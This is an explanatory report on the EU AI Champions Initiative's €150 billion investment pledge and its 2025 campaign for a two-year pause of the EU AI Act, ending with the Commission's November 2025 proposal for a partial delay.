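# The EU AI Champions Initiative and the 2025 campaign to delay the EU AI Act

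## February 2025: the coalition, its €150 billion pledge and the law it wanted simplified

The EU AI Champions Initiative is a coalition of European companies led by General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm. It launched in Paris in February 2025, offering €150 billion in investment and asking for simpler rules. In July 2025, chief executives from the coalition asked the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, to pause key parts of the AI Act for two years. The Commission refused but proposed a partial delay that November, and an amended version of the proposal became law in July 2026.

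### The AI Act and its original dates

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 but had little immediate effect because its duties were to start in stages over the next three years. How strict they are depends mostly on a system's purpose. The Act bans a few practices, including social scoring. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, minimal-risk systems face little oversight, while limited-risk systems have transparency obligations. A chatbot, for instance, must make clear that it is a machine.

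Most of the work for companies comes from high-risk systems, which fall in between. Their providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and make sure that a person can oversee the system. A stand-alone high-risk system has these duties attached because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as recruitment, credit scoring or policing. A product-embedded high-risk system, such as software in a medical device, is covered because it is a safety part of a product that other EU laws, listed in Annex I, already regulate.

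The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Providers must document their models, pass information to the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

| Original date | What was to start |
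|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, and most of the rest of the Act |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for product-embedded high-risk systems |

The long lead time allowed for the writing of harmonised standards, which European standards bodies produce at the Commission's request. Companies usually show that they comply with EU product law by following these standards, because authorities presume that a product built to them meets the law. The standards bodies were still writing the ones for high-risk AI when the coalition appeared in public. The bans had applied for eight days by then, and almost all of its members' obligations under the Act were still to come.

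### The coalition and the firm behind it

The companies announced their alliance on Monday 10 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted in Paris. According to the launch press release, which appears in full in Electronic Specifier's *€150 billion for AI-related opportunities in Europe*, the alliance would be unveiled at the Élysée, the presidential palace. Straight afterwards, selected chief executives would discuss the steps needed for a "drastically simplified AI regulatory framework" with Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the leaders of 15 member states.

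According to the press release, more than 60 companies launched the initiative. The list of founding partners in Nordic Life Science's *60+ European companies launch the 'EU AI Champions Initiative'* has 71 names, from Airbus, ASML, Siemens and Volkswagen to start-ups a few years old. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported 110 member companies by July 2025. On its website, the EU AI Champions Initiative now claims more than 110 organisations, with a combined market value above $3 trillion and over 3.7 million jobs in Europe. Companies apply through a form that the organising team reviews, so the figures show which companies lend their names and perhaps little else. Despite the "EU" in its name, the coalition is a private body outside the EU's institutions.

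Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, who heads General Catalyst's European business, coordinated the groundwork and signed the coalition's mission statement on its behalf. She joined the firm when it merged in 2023 with La Famiglia, the Berlin early-stage investor she had founded. She also sat on the boards of Mistral and Helsing, two of the coalition's best-known start-ups, according to Lewin (2024), in *General Catalyst partner and Helsing, Mistral board member Jeannette zu Fürstenberg*. Mistral is a French developer of large language models, and Helsing is a Munich company that makes military AI.

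General Catalyst had money in both, and in several other members. General Catalyst's review of its European business lists Helsing, Mistral, the payroll company Deel and the customer-service start-up Parloa. Her profile page, General Catalyst's *Jeannette zu Fürstenberg*, also lists the personnel-software company Personio among her early investments. Tech.eu's portfolio list includes three more founding members: Black Forest Labs, which makes image-generating models, the insurance-software company Shift Technology, and Sword Health, presumably the "Sword" of the founding list. That makes at least eight of the 71. Most of the others are large industrial groups, banks and retailers in which General Catalyst has no known stake. They had their own reasons to worry about the AI Act, as buyers of AI or as makers of products that contain it.

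### What the coalition wanted changed

General Catalyst's *An Ambitious Agenda for European AI* (2025), a report of about fifty pages, set out the policy programme. Zu Fürstenberg and four colleagues wrote it, drawing on conversations with leaders of more than 60 organisations. Its economic argument relies on figures from the consultancy McKinsey. The press release advertised a gain in annual productivity of "up to 3%" by 2030, but the report's chart gives that figure for fast adoption, with all the working time that automation frees put to other use. With slow adoption the gain is 0.2 or 0.3%. The report also misstates McKinsey's $575 billion of added value a year as €575 billion.

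The report is more concrete about the AI Act. It relays complaints from companies that could not work out which risk category their products belonged in. As a result, start-ups could not give customers and investors a reliable roadmap. Larger companies were also unsure whether they counted as the provider of a system or only as its user, which determines their obligations. The report also points to a conflict with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The AI Act requires high-quality training data, while the GDPR restricts companies' reuse of personal data for purposes other than the one they collected it for.

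Their other complaint is about enforcement. Each member state chooses its own supervisory authorities and penalties, so a start-up that wants to sell across the Union may face 27 compliance schemes. At the same summit, von der Leyen defended the Act as one set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones. Both have a point, because the Act is a single text enforced by 27 sets of authorities. Guidance and coordination might help with that problem, but delay would not.

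The remedies in the report are indeed of that sort. It asks for guidelines well ahead of the deadlines, uniform enforcement across member states, no new layers of regulation, and rules that address "real harms, rather than hypothetical risks". It also wants the burden to move from models to applications, so that the company behind a general-purpose model would supply documentation while regulators concentrated on particular uses. It does not ask for a pause. It even allows that trust in European rules could help to sell AI in finance, healthcare and energy. The remaining recommendations deal with data sharing, finance, infrastructure, and public trust and skills. (The authors announce six areas for action and list five, and the press release repeats the slip.)

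Several of these requests would have helped General Catalyst's holdings. Lighter duties for models favour model makers such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs. The report calls on governments to use large procurement budgets to act as early "anchor customer" for a group of emerging AI companies. It also calls on the Commission to absorb some of the risk when banks and venture capital firms finance fast-growing AI companies. Five of the nine case studies in the chapters on aerospace and cars feature Helsing, Mistral, PhysicsX or Applied Intuition, all of which General Catalyst's *Tripling Down on Mistral AI* presents as companies the firm backs.

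A coalition that brings start-ups together with Airbus, Siemens and Mercedes-Benz also benefits the start-ups' shareholders. This is not improper, and the firm openly advertises its investments. But the research is described in the acknowledgements as "independent and fact-based", and "independent" is hard to accept when the report's publisher organised the coalition, owned stakes in its members and was one of the investors behind the €150 billion.

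### The €150 billion

The press release said that more than 20 international investors "stand ready to spend" €150 billion on AI in Europe over five years if Europe first built a "competition-driven AI framework" that was clear and well targeted and offered projects worth backing. It named only ten of them: Balderton, Blackstone, CVC, DST Global, EQT, General Catalyst, Insight, KKR, Lightspeed and Warburg Pincus. These are venture capital and private equity firms, many of them American. The release gave no amount for any individual investor.

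The heading above that sentence uses the word "earmarked", which suggests money that has been set aside. The sentence itself is much looser. It includes no schedule or list of projects, and it leaves open who would decide whether Europe had met the condition, so an investor that spent nothing could answer that the framework was still too complicated.

The €150 billion combined "new capital and previously raised funds", in proportions that the release did not disclose. Venture capital and private equity firms typically collect money from their clients and invest it over several years, so part of the sum was already in their hands and might have gone into European AI anyway. In 2024, before the coalition existed, General Catalyst's leaders told the start-up news site Sifted, for example, that the firm planned to invest $1 billion a year in Europe. Five years of that would come to about 3% of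 the total. The pledge also covered data centres, energy and businesses that apply AI. Under that definition, a private equity firm could count the purchase of a power company, as long as some of the electricity went to data centres.

Most of these qualifications disappeared within a day. Fortune (2025) kept the word "earmarked", in quotation marks. Euronews (2025) and RAND's *At the Paris AI Summit, Europe Charts Its Course* (2025) reported a plan to invest €150 billion. The most consequential restatement came from Commission President von der Leyen, who on 11 February welcomed a coalition that "pledges" €150 billion "from providers, investors and industry" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). She then announced that the Commission could top this up by €50 billion through a new programme, InvestAI, to mobilise €200 billion in all.

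Three quarters of the EU's headline figure was thus a conditional offer by private funds. The European Commission's written announcement, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), gives the total without mentioning the coalition, but it does explain the public part. InvestAI was to include a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The EU budget would carry some of the fund's risk for other investors. The Commission's first contribution would come from existing programmes, such as Digital Europe, Horizon Europe and InvestEU. Both the private and public parts of the €200 billion therefore included money raised or budgeted before the summit.

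### Where the money went

Later in 2025, *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a society of computer scientists called the Association for Computing Machinery, tried to find out who was paying. *Can EU's €200B 'InvestAI' Initiative Close Europe's AI Gap* reports that EU officials declined repeated requests to discuss progress in finding contributors. A spokesperson referred the magazine to the coalition, which had "pledged" the €150 billion. The coalition also declined an interview. Its spokeswoman wrote that the key investors "stand ready to activate" the money, but gave no further details. The Commission was still treating the sum as a promise, while the coalition described it as conditionally as it had in February.

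The same article cites Stanford University's estimate that private investors put $109.1 billion into AI in the United States in 2024 alone. The coalition's €150 billion comes to €30 billion a year if spread evenly over five years. If all of it had been new money, that would have been a large sum for Europe, but still well short of what American companies were already receiving.

The coalition gave a first running total on 18 November 2025, when Germany and France held a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin. It said investors and companies had mobilised around €20 billion for European AI companies and projects since the launch, according to *Europe's technology leaders organise against "Big Tech"*, an article by Kerkmann and Bomke (2025) in the German business daily Handelsblatt. An even pace over five years would have produced a little over €22 billion in those nine months, so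 the pledge appeared to be nearly on schedule. But "mobilised" could cover money that a company had received, money under contract, or an intention in a press release. The coalition gave the figure without listing the deals, naming the investors or separating new capital from old.

The Berlin announcements give some idea of what the coalition counted as investment. It said they amounted to about €1 billion in AI-related investment. AFP's *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'* (2025) reports 18 partnerships and attributes the figures to "an EU initiative", probably misled by the coalition's name. Kerkmann and Bomke describe seven of the summit's announcements, most of them contracts or cooperation agreements between companies. Mercedes-Benz would use Black Forest Labs' image models in marketing and design, and Allianz would use Parloa's software to handle routine customer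 enquiries. Helsing and Mistral extended an existing partnership on military AI. The German software company SAP and the French cloud provider Bleu agreed to help each other in a crisis.

Only one of the seven includes a stated sum. Nextcloud, an office software maker that is not among the coalition's founders, planned to spend €250 million on its own products over five years. Kerkmann and Bomke do not mention money from the ten investors named in February in any of the seven. Such agreements may be worth more to a young company than another funding round, because they bring in revenue. But they are not investors' capital, so adding them to the €150 billion makes the total hard to interpret. Three of the seven involve companies in General Catalyst's portfolio. Tech.eu now lists a fourth, the Finnish satellite operator Iceye, which announced a joint venture with the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall.

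In Berlin, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said companies were pledging €12 billion for Europe's digital future, and AFP noted that he gave no details. The reporting does not attribute that sum to the coalition, and its relation to the €1 billion is unclear.

As of December 2026, the coalition appears to have published no itemised account of the €150 billion. The latest known total is the €20 billion that it said had been mobilised by November 2025, nine months after the pledge. It is not known how much its investors have bound themselves to provide or how much they have spent.

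European AI companies have received investment since the pledge. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z on Mistral AI’s €3 Billion Series* (2026). Samsung led the round, and two of the ten named investors took part: EQT, through a fund it manages that co-led the round, and General Catalyst. The coalition has not defined what counts toward the €150 billion, so it is unclear whether any of this money does. General Catalyst had backed Mistral repeatedly before the pledge and had good reason to invest again without it.

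Other Europeans in the field were still asking for capital in October 2026, when 59 founders, scientists and business leaders wrote to the EU's heads of government that Europe was competing with "a fraction of the capital" of its rivals. Their letter, The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), does not mention the coalition. It acknowledges the tens of billions that the EU had allocated to gigafactories and asks for much more, from public budgets and from pension funds and insurers. The letter was written to influence the negotiations over the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, and its signatories had an interest in describing a shortage.

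## July 2025: the chief executives' letter asking for a two-year pause

In February 2025 the coalition wanted guidance, uniform enforcement and lighter rules, but did not ask for a delay. On 3 July its chief executives published an open letter calling for a two-year pause. By then governments, trade associations and the Commission had been discussing a delay for weeks.

### Earlier calls for a delay

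The device came from sustainability law. On 26 February 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the EU's rules on sustainability reporting and supply chains, and put the new dates in a separate short law. Linklaters' *EU* (2025) reports that this gave two more years to large companies that had not yet begun reporting and to smaller listed ones. The largest companies also got an extra year before they had to check their supply chains for abuses. The Council of the EU, where member states' ministers vote, adopted the law on 14 April, 47 days after the proposal. It appeared in the Official Journal two days later, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Omnibus I stop the clock directive published in OJ* (2025). The Law Society of Ireland's *EU members back sustainability-rules delays* (2025) reports that Parliament and the Council had agreed to deal with the dates first so that they would have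 time to consider changes to the substance.

In May the news service MLex reported that the Commission was considering the same step for the AI Act, according to PYMNTS. The Polish government, which then chaired the Council, put the idea to ministers in a paper dated 2 June, *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (Council of the European Union, 2025). The paper lists suggestions from stakeholders, including one to postpone laws when compliance tools such as standards were not available, with the AI Act as an example. Poland had invited business associations to a round table in April, including BusinessEurope, DigitalEurope and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU. The coalition is not on the list of participants.

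Ministers discussed the paper in Luxembourg on 6 June. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told them that if standards and guidelines were late, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act". Andrews reports in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that the ministers disagreed about how far to go. Jan Kavalirek, the Czech deputy industry minister, wanted to postpone everything that did not yet apply by two years, very close to what the coalition requested four weeks later. Spain's digital minister, Oscar López Águeda, preferred "synchronizing our clocks" to stopping them.

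Poland wanted a delay with conditions. As Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*, reported, the Polish deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, would postpone only those duties whose compliance tools were missing. Bertuzzi also understood that talks inside the Commission had so far covered only the high-risk rules. Later in June the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, complained that the Act was taking effect without common standards, according to Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?*

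Kristersson's complaint prompted another open letter, which is easily confused with the coalition's. Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health-technology company Kry, drafted it within days and gathered close to 30 supporters, mostly start-up founders and investors. They included Anton Osika of Lovable, which makes AI coding software, and the investor and podcaster Harry Stebbings. Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) first reported the letter on 30 June. The founders wanted a pause with no fixed term, lasting until the law was clear, according to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025). Their main worry was that small companies, unlike large ones, could not afford the lawyers. The two groups partly overlapped. Quinn, in *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act*, names the Dutch mapping company TomTom among the founders' supporters,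 and TomTom also signed the coalition's letter. Deel, which General Catalyst had invested in, signed only the founders' letter.

### What the chief executives asked for

The full text of the July letter is on the EU AI Champions Initiative's website. The chief executives addressed it to Commission President von der Leyen, Virkkunen, the industry commissioner Stéphane Séjourné and the economy commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis. They welcomed "recent discussions" about postponing the Act and urged the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" before key obligations took effect. The pause was meant to give companies time to comply and the EU time to simplify the rules further. The signatories wrote that they had developed detailed proposals, but the letter contains none of them.

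These two purposes conflict, because a company that used the two years to prepare would be preparing for rules that the EU was rewriting at the same time.

The requested pause covered the duties for high-risk systems, due to start in August 2026, and those for general-purpose models, due to start in August 2025. The signatories did not mention August 2027, when the duties for product-embedded systems were to start. Read literally, their request would have moved the date for stand-alone systems to August 2028 but left the date for product-embedded ones at August 2027, a year earlier. They almost certainly did not want that, since one of them was Philips, which makes medical equipment. They probably meant "high-risk AI systems" to cover both groups, but the letter does not specify how much extra time products would get.

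The request came too late for general-purpose models. Providers' duties were to start 30 days after the letter appeared, and even the hurried delay to the sustainability rules had taken 47 days. The Commission did not expect to propose changes to its digital laws until the last quarter of the year. Standerski had seen this problem in June and suggested that, as a stopgap, the Commission informally promise not to take member states to court for failing to implement the rules, but the chief executives made no such proposal.

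### Who signed, and who did not

The signatories included the heads of Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, BNP Paribas and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. Chief technology officer Grazia Vittadini signed for Lufthansa, Arthur Mensch for Mistral and Robin Rombach for Black Forest Labs. General Catalyst had backed Mistral, Black Forest Labs and two other signatories, Parloa and Personio.

Press reports differ on the number of signatories. SiliconANGLE, drawing on the Financial Times, gave 44 chief executives; heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* gave 46; and Quinn gave 49. The list printed in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* explains most of the difference. Its 50 entries are 46 companies, three associations and the coalition itself. The figure of 46 therefore seems to count only companies,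 although heise online described them as companies, forums and associations. The total is 49 without the coalition. The 44 may come from an earlier version of the list.

Eight more signatories joined later, and the coalition's page now lists 58: 52 companies, five associations and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg for the coalition. Even if all 52 companies were members, fewer than half of the coalition's 110 companies signed. The Decoder's *ASML, Airbus and Mistral call for postponement of EU AI law* (2025) reports that SAP and Spotify were members but did not sign.

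Siemens, a founding partner of the coalition, did not sign either. China Daily listed it as a signatory, but the company that signed was Siemens Energy, which is separate. Later in July, Siemens's chief executive, Roland Busch, told the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung that he had declined to sign a letter calling for a delay because it did not go far enough. Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* attributes this letter to companies including Google and Meta, probably by mistake. osna.fm's *EU AI Rules Need a Reboot, Say Tech Giants*, which also covers the interview, does not mention Google or Meta. It has Busch referring to a letter in which various industry representatives urged the Commission to halt the rules temporarily, which fits the coalition's letter.

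Busch said he saw no point in pausing the law only to bring in a stricter version later. He wanted substantive changes in the meantime. The signatories also wanted changes, so he was closer to them than his refusal suggests. But they had committed to "simplification" without saying which duties should go.

### The missing standards

The case for the pause depends on the claims that companies could not show compliance without standards, that overlapping rules were holding back European AI, and that a pause would reassure investors.

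The claim about standards is the strongest, and several governments accepted it. Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* quotes Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, asking in October 2025, "If they can't comply, what's the point?" Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards through committees of experts, many of whom work for companies. The Commission originally asked for the standards by the end of April 2025. PYMNTS attributes the delay to the size of the task and to requirements in areas where the drafters had no established practice to build on.

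In July 2025 a journalist at a European Commission briefing cited Virkkunen as saying that the standards would be ready the following month and that companies should then have a year. If her forecast had been right, that year would have ended in August 2026, the original date for stand-alone high-risk systems, and those systems would have needed no pause.

It was badly wrong. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2604290020* (2026), an industry letter of 21 April 2026 in the German parliament's lobby register, gives the end of 2026 as the expected date for some standards and 2027 for others. On that schedule, the set would still be incomplete in December 2026, four months after the original deadline. If companies got a year after the last standards arrived, the deadline would fall in 2028, as it would have under a two-year pause. The chief executives offered no such calculation in July 2025, but the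 two years they asked for look reasonable in hindsight.

Companies can still comply with the Act when standards are late, but it is harder. A company may show in its own technical documentation that its system meets the Act without following the standards, though this costs more and authorities may disagree. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems can assess compliance themselves. The Act also allows the Commission to issue "common specifications" in place of standards that are not delivered.

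Makers of products such as medical devices have fewer options because they often need a certificate from a notified body, an outside testing organisation. According to the April 2026 letter, authorities had not yet formally designated any notified bodies for high-risk AI. The argument for more time was therefore strongest for AI systems built into products, but the chief executives had left out the date for those systems.

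A delay could also slow the standards, because companies that help write them would have less reason to hurry. This risk came up in Standerski's interview with Bertuzzi. To address it, Poland proposed making any delay depend on whether the tools were ready. The coalition asked for a fixed two-year delay, which would have applied even if the standards had arrived a month later.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

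The standards for high-risk systems do not apply to general-purpose models, whose providers were waiting for the Code of Practice. Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025) notes that the Code was due in early May 2025 and was still unfinished when the letter appeared. This was a fair complaint, since providers had only a month left before their obligations began. But the Commission published the Code on 10 July, a week after the letter, which left providers about three weeks to study it, and a few more months would have made up for the delay. Providers also had some protection already. The timetable in Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act facing an uncertain future* (2025) shows that the penalties due to start in August 2025 did not include those for general-purpose models.

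Most of the signatories buy such models rather than develop them. The duties benefit buyers by obliging developers to supply the documentation that General Catalyst had asked for in its February report. A two-year pause would have delayed that documentation until August 2027.

Some buyers were more worried about losing access to the models. Hugo Weber of Mirakl, a French e-commerce software company that signed the letter, told Sifted (*Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act*, 2025) that American developers might leave the EU if it regulated too much, and that European companies would then have to use weaker tools. This argument supports lighter rules but has little to do with whether the Code was late.

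### Overlapping rules

The chief executives complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" but gave no examples. Weber was more specific, saying that Mirakl was comfortable with 90% of the Act but that nobody could define the "substantial modification" that turns a company using an AI system into its provider. He also objected to 27 national regulators interpreting the law differently.

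The Polish paper contains more examples. Stakeholders complained that a company using an algorithm to allocate work would have to assess it in advance every year under the AI Act, and afterwards every two years under the EU's directive on platform work. Operators of critical infrastructure faced close deadlines under two laws at once. Such duplication is a burden, but the paper suggests remedies other than a pause, including joint guidance, aligned assessment cycles and a forum for regulators to coordinate enforcement. It mentions stopping the clock only as an answer to missing compliance tools.

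In July 2025 the high-risk duties did not yet apply to anyone, so the overlaps could have held back European AI only if companies acted in anticipation, for instance by shelving a project. The letter gives no evidence that this happened. Busch's sharpest criticism was of a law that a pause in the AI Act would not have changed, the Data Act, which governs how companies use and share data. He called it "toxic" for digital business models.

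One can also argue that the Act reduces duplication. In 2026 Busch, SAP's chief executive Christian Klein and others again called for industrial AI to be free of overlapping rules. The TÜV Association, which represents German testing companies, replied that uniform rules for high-risk AI across products were the core of the Act, according to heise online's *Wake-up call from industry*. The association's members earn money from testing, so it is not neutral either.

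Civil society groups saw the push for simplification as a threat to people's rights, and on 9 July they wrote to the Commission in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). EDRi, a European network of digital rights organisations, counts 52 experts, academics and organisations behind the letter in its *Open letter* (2025). Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify* gives 43 associations, presumably leaving out the individuals. The letter responded mainly to the Commission's statements and to meetings in the Council. It asked the Commission to abandon deregulation and focus on enforcing existing laws. It also recalled that the first omnibus, the package behind the sustainability delay, had been widely criticised for targeting environmental safeguards.

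Their reply raises a drawback of the pause that the chief executives left out. The high-risk duties are meant to protect people such as job applicants, borrowers and suspects, whose prospects may depend on an AI system's output. Those people would have waited two more years for protection, and simplification might then have reduced it.

### The signal to investors

The chief executives wrote that a postponement would send investors around the world "a strong signal" that Europe was serious about competitiveness. Some people at start-ups shared their concern about investment. Julia Elf, who co-founded Schildt's newer company Elfcare, told Sifted that investors might avoid European companies because of the extra legal risk.

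A pause could just as easily add to that risk. Virkkunen told ministers in June that the debate about a delay had already created uncertainty and made companies less willing to engage with the process. Kai Zenner is head of office to the German MEP Axel Voss, who had warned during the negotiations that the deadlines were too short, but Zenner told Andrews that the worst outcome would be for the EU to appear to give up its plans at the first opposition. *Don't abandon our values*, an opinion article published by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, similarly argues that a significant delay would suggest that the EU had lost confidence in its ambitions.

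A pause helps investors who fear the cost of complying in 2026. But a pause for unspecified simplification makes things worse for those who fear not knowing what the law will require, at least until the new text is final. A short delay with the duties unchanged would have avoided most of that problem, but the signatories also wanted the rules reopened.

The letter offers no evidence of what investors themselves wanted. The coalition was well placed to provide some, because in February more than 20 investors had made their €150 billion conditional on a clearer framework, but the chief executives did not mention the money.

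## July to November 2025: the Commission refuses, then proposes a partial delay

The Commission answered the chief executives the next day, at its midday briefing on 4 July. A Bloomberg journalist asked when it would say yes or no to stopping the clock, and spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause. *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (Foo, 2025), a Reuters report, described this as a rejection of pressure from companies and several governments. On 19 November, however, the Commission proposed a partial delay.

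### What Regnier refused

Regnier's reason was that Parliament and the Council had written the starting dates into the AI Act, and the Commission had to enforce the Act as it stood. Only another regulation can change the dates, and Parliament and the Council can adopt one only if the Commission proposes it.

This explains why the Commission could not suspend the duties itself. But it was free to propose a pause, as the chief executives had asked, so the legal reason did not really address their request.

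Regnier was also less categorical than his first words suggested. In the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), he pointed to the simplification package planned for later in the year and said the date from which companies would commit to the Code of Practice was open to discussion. Another journalist reminded him that Virkkunen had told Politico the Commission would decide the following month whether to stop the clock. Regnier neither confirmed nor corrected this. According to the IAPP, a second spokesperson told Euractiv that "all options remain open" for the package.

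### The general-purpose duties start on time

The Commission received the finished Code of Practice on 10 July. Thirteen independent experts had drafted it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to King & Spalding's *No 'Stop the Clock' For the EU AI Act* (2025). Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is only for providers of the most powerful ones. On 1 August the Commission confirmed the Code as a way to show compliance with the Act, and the Act's duties for these providers began the next day.

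Mistral, whose chief executive had signed the July letter four weeks earlier, was among the first 26 companies to sign the European Commission's AI Code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's list of signatories includes Black Forest Labs, which had also signed the letter. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code as well. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

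A company could sign the Code and still want a delay. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, which made the Code attractive once the duties were certain to start. Still, Mistral's signature makes it harder to argue that European developers could not cope with the August date.

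The Act also gave model providers more time before enforcement than the July letter implied. King & Spalding note that authorities could enforce the duties from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models already on the market. Enforcement for existing models would begin the same month the chief executives' proposed two-year pause would have ended. The pause would have delayed enforcement for new models by a year and postponed the legal duties themselves.

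### September to November: a narrower refusal

On 16 September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, spoke at a conference on his 2024 report about Europe's competitiveness. The chief executives had cited his diagnosis in July. Draghi called the AI Act "a source of uncertainty", Euronews reported, though he said the first rules, including the bans, had caused little trouble. He wanted the Commission to pause the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks", according to Pinsent Masons. He did not say how long the pause should last or ask for it to cover general-purpose models.

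Draghi had more standing in Brussels than any of the companies, because the Commission had asked for his report and was measuring itself against it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, 'radical simplification' of GDPR*, wrote that his speech added weight to talks on a delay that were already under way. On the day of the speech, the Commission opened a four-week call for evidence on the package and held a workshop with companies on the AI Act.

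Six days later Yvo Volman, the Commission's director for data, told Parliament's civil liberties committee, "There is not going to be an overall moratorium on the AI Act." Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025) presented this as another refusal, and it did reject the coalition's request. But unlike Regnier's earlier "no pause", the word "overall" left room for a delay to the high-risk duties alone.

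The Commission seems to have settled the details late. On 10 November, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the draft package merged several data laws but did not change the AI Act's dates. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, some had also expected a flat one-year delay. The package had two proposals, one mostly on data and one on the AI Act, so the draft Table.Media described may have been only one of them.

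### The mechanism proposed on 19 November

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would have replaced the fixed starting dates for high-risk duties with a trigger and final dates. The trigger was a formal Commission decision confirming that companies had adequate support for complying, which could mean harmonised standards, common specifications or Commission guidelines. The duties would start six months after the decision for stand-alone systems and twelve months after for product-embedded ones. If the Commission made no decision, or made it too late, they would start on the final dates anyway.

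| | Stand-alone high-risk systems | Product-embedded high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Original start | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Start after a Commission decision | 6 months | 12 months |
| Latest possible start | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Longest possible delay | 16 months | 12 months |

For example, if the Commission had confirmed on 1 February 2027 that support was ready, the duties would have started on 1 August 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 1 February 2028 for product-embedded ones. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the start date for stand-alone systems, because the six-month wait would have ended after the final date.

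Member states asked why the Commission had not just moved the dates. The Commission replied in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) that the original timetable had not matched the time needed to prepare, and that the trigger linked the duties to tools offering legal certainty. It added that the final dates would make the timetable predictable. That is only partly convincing, since a provider of recruitment software might have learned its actual deadline just six months ahead.

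Under the proposal, the high-risk duties could also have started before the standards were finished, either by Commission decision or on the final dates. The Commission could count its own guidelines as sufficient support, and it told member states that it was preparing interim guidelines while work on the standards continued.

For some products, the delay would have been permanent. The Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk requirements take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Under the proposal, selling a single unit before that date would have exempted later units of the same type and model. A company could have launched a recruitment tool in November 2027 and kept selling it unchanged without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities would still have had to comply by August 2030.

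The proposal did not change the start dates of the general-purpose AI duties or the bans, both of which already applied. It also kept the main requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight. Most transparency duties would still start in August 2026, but providers of generative AI systems already on the market would have until February 2027 to mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable way.

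The Commission did propose some substantive relief elsewhere. Companies would no longer have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and providers who concluded that an Annex III system was not high-risk would no longer have to register it. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit, would oversee applications whose developer had also built the underlying general-purpose model. This partly met General Catalyst's February request for uniform enforcement, but mainly for model developers. The change excluded AI in regulated products, which mattered more to the coalition's industrial members.

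### Late standards and missing authorities

The Commission's official explanation was that preparations had fallen behind. Parliament and the Council kept this explanation in recital 2 of the final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. According to the recital, late standards and delays in setting up national supervision and testing had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The evidence is in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). In a public consultation that spring, 62 companies developing AI named missing standards, guidance and other tools as the main obstacle. In September the Commission surveyed companies that had volunteered to apply parts of the Act early, and only 44 answered. About half reported problems with delayed standards. A fifth of those asked about costs expected compliance to cost at least 80% more without standards or similar tools,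 though they were estimating the cost of rules that did not yet apply. In a separate panel of small companies, 18% complained about access to standards and guidance, while 30% complained about not knowing which rules applied to them, a problem that a later deadline does little to solve.

Most businesses that responded to the autumn call for evidence wanted a later start for the high-risk duties. Some proposed a grace period without penalties, usually of a year. Others wanted the duties to start only once the standards were available, with suggested delays of 6 to 24 months, or preferred different dates for different sectors. Almost all the NGOs that responded opposed a delay, partly because it would discourage companies about to invest in compliance. Businesses and their associations sent 63% of the 512 responses, so the balance of opinion partly reflects who took part. The Commission skipped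 an impact assessment on the ground that there were no policy options to compare, which is odd because respondents had just proposed several.

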